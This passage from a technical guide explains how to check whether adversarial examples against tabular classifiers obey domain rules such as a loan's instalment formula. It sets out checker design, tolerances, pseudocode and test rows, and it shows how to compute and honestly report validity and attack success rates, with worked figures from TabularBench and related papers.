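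Even this calculation is optimistic if the attack uses Ω. The bank test altered rows at random, while an attack keeps changing a row until Ω accepts it. The accepted rows then tend to come from gaps in the rules, as happened with the links on the phishing pages. A tester should sample the rows that the attack finally produces, because randomly altered rows may make the rules look better than they are.

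Training a generator to imitate real data doesn't remove the need for rules either. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues cites a figure of up to 99% invalid rows for generative models. This figure comes from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), in which Stoian and colleagues trained five generators on six datasets and counted the rows that broke at least one rule. The table shows three of the datasets.

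| Generator | Phishing addresses | Lending Club loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 11.1% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| TableGAN | 4.9% | 6.1% | 96.4% |
| CTGAN | 3.1% | 11.8% | 99.9% |
| TVAE | 3.0% | 3.9% | 99.9% |
| GOGGLE | 5.9% | 13.1% | 78.2% |

The maximum is thus 100%. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure when citing the same work. But the maximum is of little use for predicting how often a particular generator will break the rules. TVAE broke them in 3.0% of the phishing rows and 99.9% of the intensive-care rows.

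The figures for loans are low partly because the test covered only linear inequalities, which left out the instalment formula. Generators rarely learn to satisfy an exact equation just by imitating data. Zhao and colleagues tested four generators in 2026, including a diffusion model. On each of the five datasets whose constraints included equations, between 98.2% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one equation. Most of the loans that passed in 2024 would probably fail if the rules included the instalment formula.

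Repairing rows only guarantees the rules that the repair covers. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, a layer enforced every linear rule on the generated rows, and none of them broke a linear rule afterwards. The test then added "either/or" rules, and every repaired row that WGAN generated for the House dataset broke at least one of these.

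## Checking whether a generated row is valid

An attack outputs a list of numbers, often rescaled and with fractions where there should be whole numbers. A tester has to convert that list back into a loan record before checking whether it is valid. The first four of the nine steps below build the row as the lender's system would store it, and the other five test that row without changing it.

1. Undo the scaling. The rules are in dollars, months and accounts, but many models read columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If open accounts span 90, the software stores 8 accounts as 0.089, and rounding at that point would give 0.
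2. Decode the categories. In each one-hot group, set the largest column to 1 and the others to 0. Move an ordered category, such as the term, to the nearest permitted value.
3. Round the integers. Use proper rounding, because converting to an integer in most programming languages just drops the decimals. A count of 8 may come back from the scaling as 7.9999999, which would become 7.
4. Recompute the features that the system computes. Suppose an attack on the 10,000-dollar loan leaves the term at 47.8 months. The formula then gives an instalment of 264.20 dollars. If decoding came afterwards, it would move the term to 36 months, for which the correct instalment is 332.14.
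5. Check types and bounds. A recomputed instalment can exceed its limit, so this has to come after step 4.
6. Compare the fixed features with the original row.
7. Check the relations.
8. Check the distance limit. Steps 2 to 4 may have moved the row, so any distance measured during the attack is out of date. The budget is in scaled units, so the tester scales the final row again first.
9. Run the classifier on the final row.

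Steps 5 to 7 could come in any order, but checking bounds first avoids some errors, such as a division by zero when the interest rate is 0%.

Steps 2 to 4 repair the generated row, which is fair in a robustness test because the lender's software would calculate the instalment anyway. A test of whether the generator produces consistent loans by itself should skip these steps, since every loan satisfies the instalment formula after step 4.

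### When the final row no longer fools the model

A made-up classifier scores each loan as (instalment ÷ 100) + (number of open accounts ÷ 5) and predicts default if the score is 4.85 or more. The original loan scores 3.32 + 1.60 = 4.92, so the classifier predicts default. Below are an attacker's three attempts to change the prediction to repayment.

| Attack's output | Score | Final row | Score |
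|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 open accounts | 4.84, repaid | 8 open accounts | 4.92, default |
| 9,900 dollars, instalment 324.00 | 4.84, repaid | Instalment 328.82 | 4.89, default |
| 9,500 dollars, instalment 332.14 | 4.92, default | Instalment 315.54 | 4.76, repaid |

A program that recorded results during the attack would wrongly count the first two loans as successes. It would also miss the third, where recomputing the instalment turns a failure into a success.

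In the first attempt, rounding down to 7 accounts would have worked, with a score of 4.72. An attack can try both neighbouring whole numbers, as long as the tester checks each resulting row from the beginning.

In Silva and colleagues' network-traffic experiment, rounding the integer features and resetting the categorical ones roughly halved the attack's success rate.

The same row must also pass every check. In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran their genetic search against a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained to detect malware. For every program they attacked, the search found a row that satisfied the rules and a row that fooled the model, but it found a single row that did both for only 39.30% of the programs.

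### How much error to forgive

A checker that requires exact equality rejects the original loan because the lender rounded the instalment from $332.143 to $332.14. A checker with a tolerance of one cent accepts it.

A tolerance of 0.01 allows a much larger error on scaled data. Suppose instalments in the training data span 1,700 dollars and the checker divides each error by that range. The tolerance then allows an error of 17 dollars. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,500 dollars and leaves the instalment at 332.14, the error is about 16.60 dollars, so the impossible row passes. With the range of 1,500 dollars assumed earlier, the limit would be 15 dollars and the row would fail. Whether the row passes therefore depends on the largest instalment in the training data.

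A tolerance is easier to judge as the size of the change it allows an attacker to make. For a 36-month loan at 1% a month, each dollar borrowed adds 0.0332 dollars to the instalment. A tolerance of 17 dollars therefore lets an attacker change the loan amount by about 512 dollars without changing the instalment, while a tolerance of one cent allows a change of about 30 cents.

A single tolerance isn't safe for every rule, even in original units. If the software stores the monthly rate of 1% as 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts any rate from 0% to 2% as unchanged. It also accepts home ownership stored as (0.995, 0.005, 0). A tolerance small enough to catch these errors would reject the genuine instalment.

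A relative tolerance, which is a fraction of the value being checked, can reject genuine rows. A common default is one part in 100,000. For the original loan, this allows an error of 0.0033 dollars, so the actual error of 0.0031 just passes. A genuine loan of 9,500 dollars fails because rounding its instalment to 315.54 causes an error of 0.0041, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.0032.

Library settings need the same care:

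- SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine-learning models, has a function that checks whether a row lies exactly on a constraint's limit, with a default tolerance of 0.0001. Applied to the instalment formula in dollars, this would reject the original loan. Applied to instalments scaled by 1,700 dollars, it would forgive 17 cents.
- TDDA, a data-validation library, lets values exceed a minimum or maximum by a proportion of that limit. An allowance of 1% raises a maximum loan of 40,000 dollars to 40,400, but it has no effect on a minimum of zero.

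The best solution is to give each rule its own tolerance, in original units, and to base it on a known source of error.

| Rule | Tolerance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instalment formula | 1 cent | Rounding to the cent causes errors of up to half a cent |
| Share of open accounts, if stored to two decimals | 0.006 | Rounding causes errors of up to 0.005 |
| Account counts are whole, and open ≤ total | None | Counts have no rounding error |
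| Term is 36 or 60 | None | There is nothing between the two values |
| Home ownership is exactly one category | None | Each column is 0 or 1 |
| Interest rate equals the original | None | The attacker can't change it |

The first two tolerances are slightly larger than the rounding error because computers store most decimals only approximately.

If the lender also rounds the interest rate, the error grows with the loan amount, up to about $1.15 for a $40,000 loan over 36 months. A tolerance of $1.15 for every loan would be too loose for small ones, because an attack could change a $1,000 loan by about $35. A tolerance of half a cent plus 0.003% of the loan amount fits 36-month loans at rates near 1%.

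Rounding error can also make an exact comparison fail on a fixed feature that hasn't changed. After scaling and unscaling, a rate of 0.01 may come back as 0.010000000000000002. The tester can convert both rates to whole numbers of the smallest unit the lender stores, such as hundredths of a percentage point, and compare those. The final row should also contain the converted rate, so that the classifier doesn't receive the rounding error.

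The number format matters for large values. TabularBench converts the data to 32-bit floating-point numbers in its example of computing penalties, a format commonly used for gradients. Between 131,072 and 262,144, these numbers are 1/64 apart, so they can't distinguish every cent in incomes around 150,000 dollars. A checker should use 64-bit numbers or whole cents.

### TabularBench's checker

TabularBench provides a checker that takes a dataset's constraints and a tolerance, and then a table of rows. Shortened, the documented example is:

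```
checker = ConstraintChecker(dataset.get_constraints(), tolerance)
out = checker.check_constraints(x.to_numpy())
```

This tolerance applies to all the constraints, and in the example the user chooses its value. An equation written with EqualConstraint can also have its own tolerance. For the loan, it is sensible to give the instalment equation a tolerance of 0.01 and set the checker's general tolerance to zero. The tester should then try rows with known errors to check that the two settings combine as intended.

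The example passes the dataset's values to the checker unscaled. Rows from an attack may still be scaled, in which case the tester has to convert them back first. The example also passes only one table, which is enough to check bounds and most relations, but not to compare fixed features with their original values. To find out whether the checker makes that comparison, the tester can give it a loan in which only the rate and the instalment have changed, consistently with each other.

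*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) checks distance separately when validating adversarial examples, using a distance function with L2 and L∞ built in. The distance must be measured again because the gradient attack by Simonetto and colleagues repairs each row after pulling it back within the budget, and the repair could move the row outside it.

According to Simonetto and colleagues, the datasets supplied with the benchmark satisfy all constraints, so they are a convenient first test of any tolerance. If the checker rejects many of their rows, the tolerance is probably too strict or the rows are in the wrong units.

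### Keeping the checker separate from the generator

If the same code generates a row and checks it, one mistake can affect both steps. For example, if a function treats a yearly interest rate as monthly, the repair step sets the wrong instalment, and a checker that calls the same function accepts it.

TabularBench has separate classes for repairing and checking rows, but a user can give both the same rule, in which case they share any error in it. Running the checker on real loans would reveal the wrong rate, but could still miss an error that affects only rare loans.

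A second method of calculation, which gives better protection than using the formula alone, is to simulate the loan by adding 1% interest each month and subtracting the instalment. After 36 payments of 332.14 dollars on a loan of 10,000 dollars, the borrower still owes about 13 cents because of rounding. The same payments on a loan of 9,500 dollars overpay it by about 715 dollars. The tolerance has to change with the method, because a half-cent error in each payment grows to about 22 cents by the end.

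Separating the checker from the attack also prevents outdated results from affecting the verdict. The checker should receive only the final row, the original row and its correct class, and ignore any "success" flag set during the attack. It can then also test rows from other sources, such as a different attack or a colleague's handwritten examples.

### The procedure as pseudocode

The first function below does steps 1 to 4, and the second does steps 5 to 9. Rates are integers in hundredths of a percentage point, so 1% is 100.

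```
finalise(output):
    row = undo_scaling(output)
    row.home = 1 for the largest column, 0 for the others
    row.term = 36 or 60, whichever is nearer
    row.open, row.total, row.rate = nearest whole numbers
    row.amount = row.amount rounded to the cent
    row.instalment = lender_software(row)
    return row

check(row, original, correct_class, budget):
    rules = {
      "finite":     every value is an ordinary number
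      "home":       each column is 0 or 1, and they sum to 1
      "term":       row.term is 36 or 60
      "counts":     row.open and row.total are whole numbers
      "bounds":     1000 <= row.amount <= 40000 and row.rate > 0
                    and row.instalment > 0 and row.open >= 0
      "rate":       row.rate == original.rate
      "total":      row.total >= original.total
      "open":       row.open <= row.total
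      "accounts":   row.open - original.open
                    <= row.total - original.total
      "instalment": abs(row.instalment - formula(row)) <= 0.01
    }
    valid  = every rule is true
    near   = distance(scale(row), scale(original)) <= budget
    fooled = model(scale(row)) != correct_class
    return rules, valid, near, fooled, (valid and near and fooled)
```

The function returns the result for each rule as well as the overall verdict. If 900 of 1,000 rows fail only the instalment rule, the likely cause is a missing repair or a wrong tolerance, and the test has shown little about the model. The separate results can also be counted to calculate a validity rate.

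The "finite" rule catches NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a division by zero during an attack can produce. Any size comparison with NaN is false, so a checker that rejects a row only when "open > total" is true will accept a row whose total is NaN. Penalties can fail in the same way, because Python's `max(0, x)` returns 0 when x is NaN. Each rule in the pseudocode is therefore a condition that must be true for the row to pass.

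### Rows for testing the checker

The checker needs its own tests. Each row below is the original loan with the listed changes. The tester should pass these rows directly to `check`, because `finalise` would repair some of the errors.

| Change to the original loan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | Pass |
| Amount 9,500, instalment 315.54 | Pass |
| Term 60, instalment 222.44 | Pass |
| Open accounts 9, total 21 | Pass |
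| Home ownership (0, 1, 0) | Pass |
| Amount 9,500, instalment still 332.14 | Reject: instalment |
| Instalment 332.16 | Reject: instalment |
| Rate 0.9%, instalment 326.44 | Reject: rate |
| Term 48, instalment 263.34 | Reject: term |
| Open accounts −1 | Reject: bounds |
| Open accounts 8.5, total 21 | Reject: counts |
| Open accounts 7, total 19 | Reject: total |
| Open accounts 10, total 21 | Reject: accounts |
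| Open accounts 21, total 20 | Reject: open and accounts |
| Home ownership (0.9, 0.1, 0) | Reject: home |
| Home ownership (1, 1, 0) | Reject: home |
| Total accounts NaN | Reject: finite, and every rule that uses the total |

Most of the rejected rows break exactly one rule, so the test can confirm that the checker reports the right one. An overall "invalid" isn't enough, because a checker with no rule about the interest rate could still reject the loan at 0.9% due to a bug in its instalment formula. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the checker validates the rate.

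The unchanged loan should be valid and within the budget, but it should not count as a successful attack if the model classifies it correctly. The tester should also run `finalise` on the scaled version of the unchanged loan and check that every value comes back the same. If the instalment comes back as 332.15, for instance, the function rounds differently from the lender's software.

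## Calculating and reporting the validity rate

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 loans that the model originally classified correctly. The attack returns one final row for each loan, and every row is within the distance limit. The checker sorts the rows into four groups.

| | Misclassified | Still classified correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Invalid | 200 | 0 | 200 |
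| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

These counts give five different rates, and papers sometimes call more than one of them "success".

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | Valid rows / generated rows = 800/1,000 | 80% |
| Raw success rate | Misclassified rows / attacked rows = 500/1,000 | 50% |
| Valid success rate | Rows both valid and misclassified / attacked rows = 300/1,000 | 30% |
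| Validity among misclassified rows | Rows both valid and misclassified / misclassified rows = 300/500 | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | Attacked rows without a valid success / attacked rows = 700/1,000 | 70% |

The valid success rate is the main result of a robustness test, because an attacker needs a single row that is both possible and misclassified.

Multiplying the validity rate by the raw success rate gives the share of rows that are both valid and successful only if valid and invalid rows fool the model equally often. Here, all 200 invalid rows fooled it, but only 300 of the 800 valid ones did (37.5%). The correct share is therefore 300 of 1,000 rows, or 30%, but multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%. Breaking a rule often makes the model easier to fool, so the product will usually be too high.

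If a paper reports only the 80% and the 50%, a reader can still work out that between 30% and 50% of the rows are both valid and misclassified. The lower limit is 30% because the two percentages add up to 130%, which is 30 points more than all the rows.

A high validity rate alone is easy to get. An attack that returns every loan unchanged scores 100% if the originals satisfy the rules, but it never fools the model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses this "identity attack" as a control. The same attack also helps check the rules. Under the 5,000 denial constraints for the bank data, unchanged clients would score only about 88%, so an attack that reaches 88% there does as well as real data.

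### Which rows are in the denominator

The 1,000 loans in the example exclude any that the model misclassified before the attack. Suppose they came from 1,250 loans of the same class, and the model misclassified the other 250. Robust accuracy over the whole class is then 700/1,250, or 56%, although the attack and its results are the same.

TabularBench reports accuracy over the whole class but attacks only the rows that the model classifies correctly. On the loan data, the attack reduces the STG model's accuracy from 66.4% to 53.6%. The resulting 46.4% error rate overstates the attack's success rate because it includes the 33.6% of loans that the model misclassified before the attack. The attack succeeded on (66.4 − 53.6)/66.4, or about 19%, of the loans it tried.

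Errors the model makes before any attack can also inflate a success rate. Ben-Tov and colleagues give a formula for attack success that divides the misclassified rows by all test rows. Their main phishing model is 94.7% accurate, so under this formula the identity attack would have a success rate of 5.3%. The rate would be 11.0% on the bank data and 13.9% on the income data.

An attack may also skip some rows. Silva and colleagues ran a version of HopSkipJump that tried to make network traffic look benign. It skipped the 263 rows that the model already classified as benign and changed the prediction for all of the other 737. They report a targeted success rate of 100% and a misclassification rate of 73.7%. Both rates are correct, because the first divides by the 737 attacked rows and the second by all 1,000.

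Testers often attack only one class, such as loans that will default, since nobody needs to disguise a good loan. Robust accuracy then leaves out errors on the other class, so a model that predicts "default" for every loan scores 100% under any attack. One of the TabNet models in TabularBench does this. Its robust accuracy on the loan data is 100%, but its accuracy over both classes is 20.1%, the share of loans that default. On the botnet data, one version of STG has a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but only 1.3% of the rows it flags are botnet traffic. A report on robust accuracy should therefore include the model's performance on the other class.

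### Reading published success rates

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues published three rates for each attack. C is the share of original rows for which the attack found a row that satisfied the rules and stayed within the distance limit. M is the share for which it found a row that fooled the model, whether or not that row was valid. C&M is the share for which it found a single row that met the conditions for both C and M. The last column below multiplies C by M to show how far the product is from the actual C&M.

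| Attack, model and data | C | M | C&M | C × M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGD, neural network, loans | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 13.59% |
| Papernot, random forest, phishing | 84.23% | 11.25% | 8.50% | 9.48% |
| Papernot, random forest, botnet | 79.36% | 13.02% | 0.00% | 10.33% |
| MoEvA2, random forest, malware | 100.00% | 100.00% | 39.30% | 100.00% |

C-PGD is the gradient attack with penalties, and MoEvA2 is the genetic search. The Papernot attack doesn't enforce the domain constraints. On the botnet data, it produced valid rows for 79% of the originals and rows that the model misclassified for 13%, but no row was both valid and misclassified. The attack may have left many rows almost unchanged, which would keep them valid without fooling the model.

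The C-PGD percentages come from 4,000 loans, so they correspond to about 2,467, 881 and 394 loans. If the attack returned one row per loan, 394 of the 881 misclassified rows, or about 45%, were valid. C isn't quite a validity rate, because it also excludes rows that satisfy every rule but are too far from the original.

In the malware row, C&M can be far below both C and M because the genetic search returns many candidates for each program, and different candidates can meet C and M. Returning many candidates can also hide a low validity rate. If a search returns 100 candidates for each of 1,000 loans and only one per loan is valid, it has found a valid row for 100% of the loans, but its validity rate is 1%. A report should therefore state how many rows the attack returned for each original.

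In the phishing results of Ben-Tov and colleagues, the validity rate is called "compliance". These attacks had to satisfy clauses mined with Valiant's algorithm.

| Attack | Compliance | Valid success |
|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| PGD, tuned and followed by a solver | 100.0% | 67.1% |
| CSP, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported it | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| PGD, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported it | 60.0% | 60.0% |
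| The same PGD, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 89.4% | 32.4% |

Three attacks have perfect compliance, yet their valid success ranges from 60.0% to 87.6%. The last two lines show that results can change when an attack is reimplemented. The older PGD attack had no public code, so Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt it, and their version produced more valid rows but succeeded about half as often.

### The same rows under different rules

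The 87.6% can't be compared with a success rate under denial constraints, even for the same model and data, because "valid" means something different in each case.

In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 attack rows are impossible. With the rules mined from the bank data, about 928 rows would satisfy the clauses and about 312 would satisfy the denial constraints, so the same file would have a validity rate of 93% or 31%, depending on which rules were used.

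In practice the files would differ as well, because an attack under looser rules has more freedom. For a fair comparison, the tester therefore reruns both attacks with the same rules and checks all the final rows with the same checker. If rerunning is impossible, checking the saved rows against a common rule set is still better than comparing the published percentages, although it favours the attack whose original rules were closer to the common set.

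### How to score invalid rows

In the example, 200 rows fooled the model but were invalid. A tester can treat them in at least three ways.

| Treatment of the 200 invalid rows | Successes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks | 300 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 300 of 800 | 62.5% |

Simonetto and colleagues use the first treatment, replacing each invalid row with its original, in their 2024 attack paper and in TabularBench. This is the right way to score what an attack achieved, since the system would reject an invalid row. However, the 70% is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a better attack might find valid rows for some of those 200 loans. The tester also has to measure validity before replacing any rows, because afterwards every invalid row has become a genuine one and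 the rate is 100%.

Evaluations also commonly count invalid rows as successes, a practice Silva and colleagues criticise in earlier work. The M column in the 2021 results also counts invalid rows, but the C&M column beside it prevents confusion.

Leaving invalid rows out of the success rate changes its denominator from one attack to the next. If an attack produced ten valid rows from 1,000 loans and all ten fooled the model, its success rate would be 100%.

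TabularBench's attack that ignores the rules did not reveal TabTransformer's weakness on the phishing data. Using this attack to compare models can also rank them in the wrong order, as the results below show. Cutmix and GOGGLE are two ways of adding synthetic rows to the training data.

| Model | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
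| RLN with Cutmix | 94.1% | 92.6% | 8.6% |
| RLN with GOGGLE | 93.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |

(The published table puts the attack that applies the rules, "CTR", before the one that ignores them, "ADV". A reader who assumes the opposite order will draw the opposite conclusion.)

Under the attack that ignores the domain constraints, RLN with Cutmix looks like the strongest model and RLN with GOGGLE the weakest. When the attack must satisfy the constraints, both are very weak and STG is far better than either. A company that chose its model by the unconstrained test would pick RLN with Cutmix, which keeps 8.6% accuracy under the constrained attack, over STG, which keeps 58.0%.

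The scoring explains the high figures. If an attack breaks the rules on most addresses, TabularBench restores the original ones, so the model appears to resist the attack. Presumably the same attack happened to produce valid rows against RLN with GOGGLE, so those counted. If invalid rows counted as successful attacks instead, the 90.1% and 92.6% would probably be much lower.

A composite score can hide the fact that its parts treat impossible rows differently. The robustness score by Silva and colleagues is 100 minus the average of the targeted success rate, the misclassification rate and the relative loss of accuracy, all in percent. Their discount for distant rows applies to the first two but not to the loss of accuracy. In the worst case among the unconstrained attacks, impossible rows therefore count for almost nothing in the first two values (0.14% and 0.12%) but in full in the third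 (81.07%). The average is 27.1%, which gives the model a score of 73 out of 100.

### Which rules fail, and by how much

The report should also count violations of each rule, because readers can't work out what to fix from an 80% validity rate alone. In the example, the 200 invalid loans might break these rules.

| Rule | Rows that break it | Rows that break only this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open accounts rise by no more than total accounts | 150 | 110 |
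| Total accounts never fall | 70 | 35 |
| The amount is between 1,000 and 40,000 dollars | 30 | 10 |

The middle column adds up to 250 because some rows break more than one rule. The last column is more useful for planning repairs. If the attack always satisfied the rule about open accounts, 110 more rows would pass and validity would rise from 80% to 91%, as long as the fix caused no new violations.

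The average share of rules that rows satisfy is a poor substitute for the share of rows that satisfy every rule. The botnet data, for example, have 360 relations. If every changed row breaks exactly one, the rows satisfy 99.7% of these relations on average, but the validity rate is zero.

The size of violations is worth reporting alongside the validity rate, but it can't replace it. Dogoulis and colleagues use squared errors, which make an attack that gets one instalment in 1,000 wrong by 100 dollars look ten times worse than one that gets all 1,000 wrong by one dollar. With a tolerance of one cent, the first attack has a validity rate of 99.9% and the second has a rate of zero.

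Reporting the median and largest error for each rule, in original units, among the rows that break it is more informative. A loan officer can judge a statement such as "Twelve instalments are wrong, by 3 dollars at the median and 100 at most."

### How certain a rate is

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n independent rows is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the valid success rate of 30% on 1,000 loans, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 27% to 33%. The validity rate among misclassified rows is calculated from only 500 rows, and its margin is 4.3 points.

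The formula fails when no attempt succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. In 2021, C-PGD succeeded on none of the 389 botnet examples. If its true success rate were p, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)³⁸⁹, which equals 5% when p is 0.77%. The true rate could therefore still be about 0.8%.

That limit applies to C-PGD and is little evidence about the model, because the genetic search succeeded on all 389 of the same examples. A low success rate should therefore be reported with the name of the attack and, preferably, the result of a stronger one.

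The rows also have to be independent. If a tester generates 100 rows from each of 10 loans, the margin of error should be based on the 10 loans, not the 1,000 rows. Randomness in the attack is a separate source of error. Simonetto and colleagues repeated their TabularBench attacks with five random seeds, and most results hardly changed, but VIME's robust accuracy on the botnet data averaged 40.8% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

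None of these margins accounts for differences in attack effort. C-PGD's valid success on loans was 8.88% after 500 steps and 10.75% after 2,000. The distance limit can matter far more. The genetic search succeeded on all the botnet examples with an L2 limit of 4 and 1,000 generations. In TabularBench, with a limit of 0.5 and 100 generations, the full attack didn't lower the accuracy of TabTransformer or STG on the botnet data. The networks also differ, so the limit may not explain the whole gap, but the two results aren't evidence of progress in defence.

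### When papers disagree about the rules

The name of a dataset isn't enough to identify its constraint set, because different papers give different numbers of relations for the same data.

| Data | Published descriptions |
|---|---|
| Loans | 10, of which 3 linear and 7 non-linear (Simonetto and colleagues, 2021, and the appendix of TabularBench); 9, all non-linear (the main text of TabularBench); 6 (Dogoulis and colleagues) |
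| Phishing | 14, of which 7 linear and 7 if-then (2021 and the appendix of TabularBench); 14, all linear (the main text of TabularBench) |
| Intensive care | 31 (the main text of TabularBench); 30 (its appendix) |
| Botnet | 360, of which 326 linear and 34 non-linear (2021); 360, all linear (TabularBench) |

Some of the differences may be harmless. "The term is 36 or 60 months" can be written as a relation or as an entry in the feature table, and moving it changes the number of relations without changing which rows pass. Similarly, some of the 34 non-linear botnet rules might be packet limits written as ratios.

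Other differences would change the results. Leaving out the instalment formula also lowers the count by one, but almost all the loans that an unconstrained attack makes inconsistent would then pass the check. If the six relations that Dogoulis and colleagues use are a subset of the original ten, the validity rate under the six must be at least as high as under the ten.

The disagreement over the botnet rules also affects how to explain why gradient attacks fail on this dataset. If every rule is linear, then linear rules can be enough to stop these attacks. If 34 rules are non-linear, those 34 might be the cause.

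Readers can settle such questions from the rule file, but not from a count. Both the rule file and the data should have version numbers. TabularBench's code examples load the Lending Club loans under two names, "lcld_v2_iid" and "lcld_time", so "the Lending Club data" could mean either.

Publishing row counts helps readers catch reporting errors. Silva and colleagues give a misclassification rate of 9.4% for one attack and a distance-adjusted rate of 10.2%, although the adjustment can only lower a rate. Their table of predictions before and after the attack shows that 94 of the 1,000 rows changed class, so the 9.4% is right. TabularBench gives STG's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data as 50.3% in one table and 63.8% in another. The 50.3% matches VIME's figure in the next column, so it may be a copying error, but readers would need the row counts to be sure.

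### A reporting checklist

The entries on the right describe the invented loan test.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacked rows and how the tester chose them | 1,000 loans that default; the model classified them correctly, out of 1,250 in that class |
| Performance before the attack, on both classes | 80% of defaulting loans and 75% of repaid loans correct |
| Rules, with a version and the status of each | Rule file version 3; 10 rules, all hard; no disputed rules |
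| Tests of the rules on real and deliberately broken rows | All 2,000 unused genuine loans pass; the rules reject 970 of 1,000 loans with one planted error |
| Tolerances and repairs before the check | 1 cent on the instalment, none elsewhere; the lender's software recalculates the instalment |
| Attack, effort and distance limit | Genetic search that applies the rules; 100 generations; L2 limit of 0.5 on scaled features; five seeds, with the first chosen in advance as the main result |
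| Rows returned for each original | One |
| The four basic counts | 300 valid and misclassified, 500 valid only, 200 misclassified only, 0 neither |
| Rates with denominators and 95% intervals | Validity 800/1,000 = 80% (77.5 to 82.5); valid success 300/1,000 = 30% (27.2 to 32.8) |
| Treatment of invalid rows | Failed attacks, counted before any replacement by the original |
| Violations of each rule, with their size | 150 rows break the rule on open accounts, by 1 account at the median and 4 at most |
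| Result for unchanged rows | 1,000 of 1,000 valid, none misclassified |
| Files | Original and final rows with matching identifiers, the rule file and the checker |
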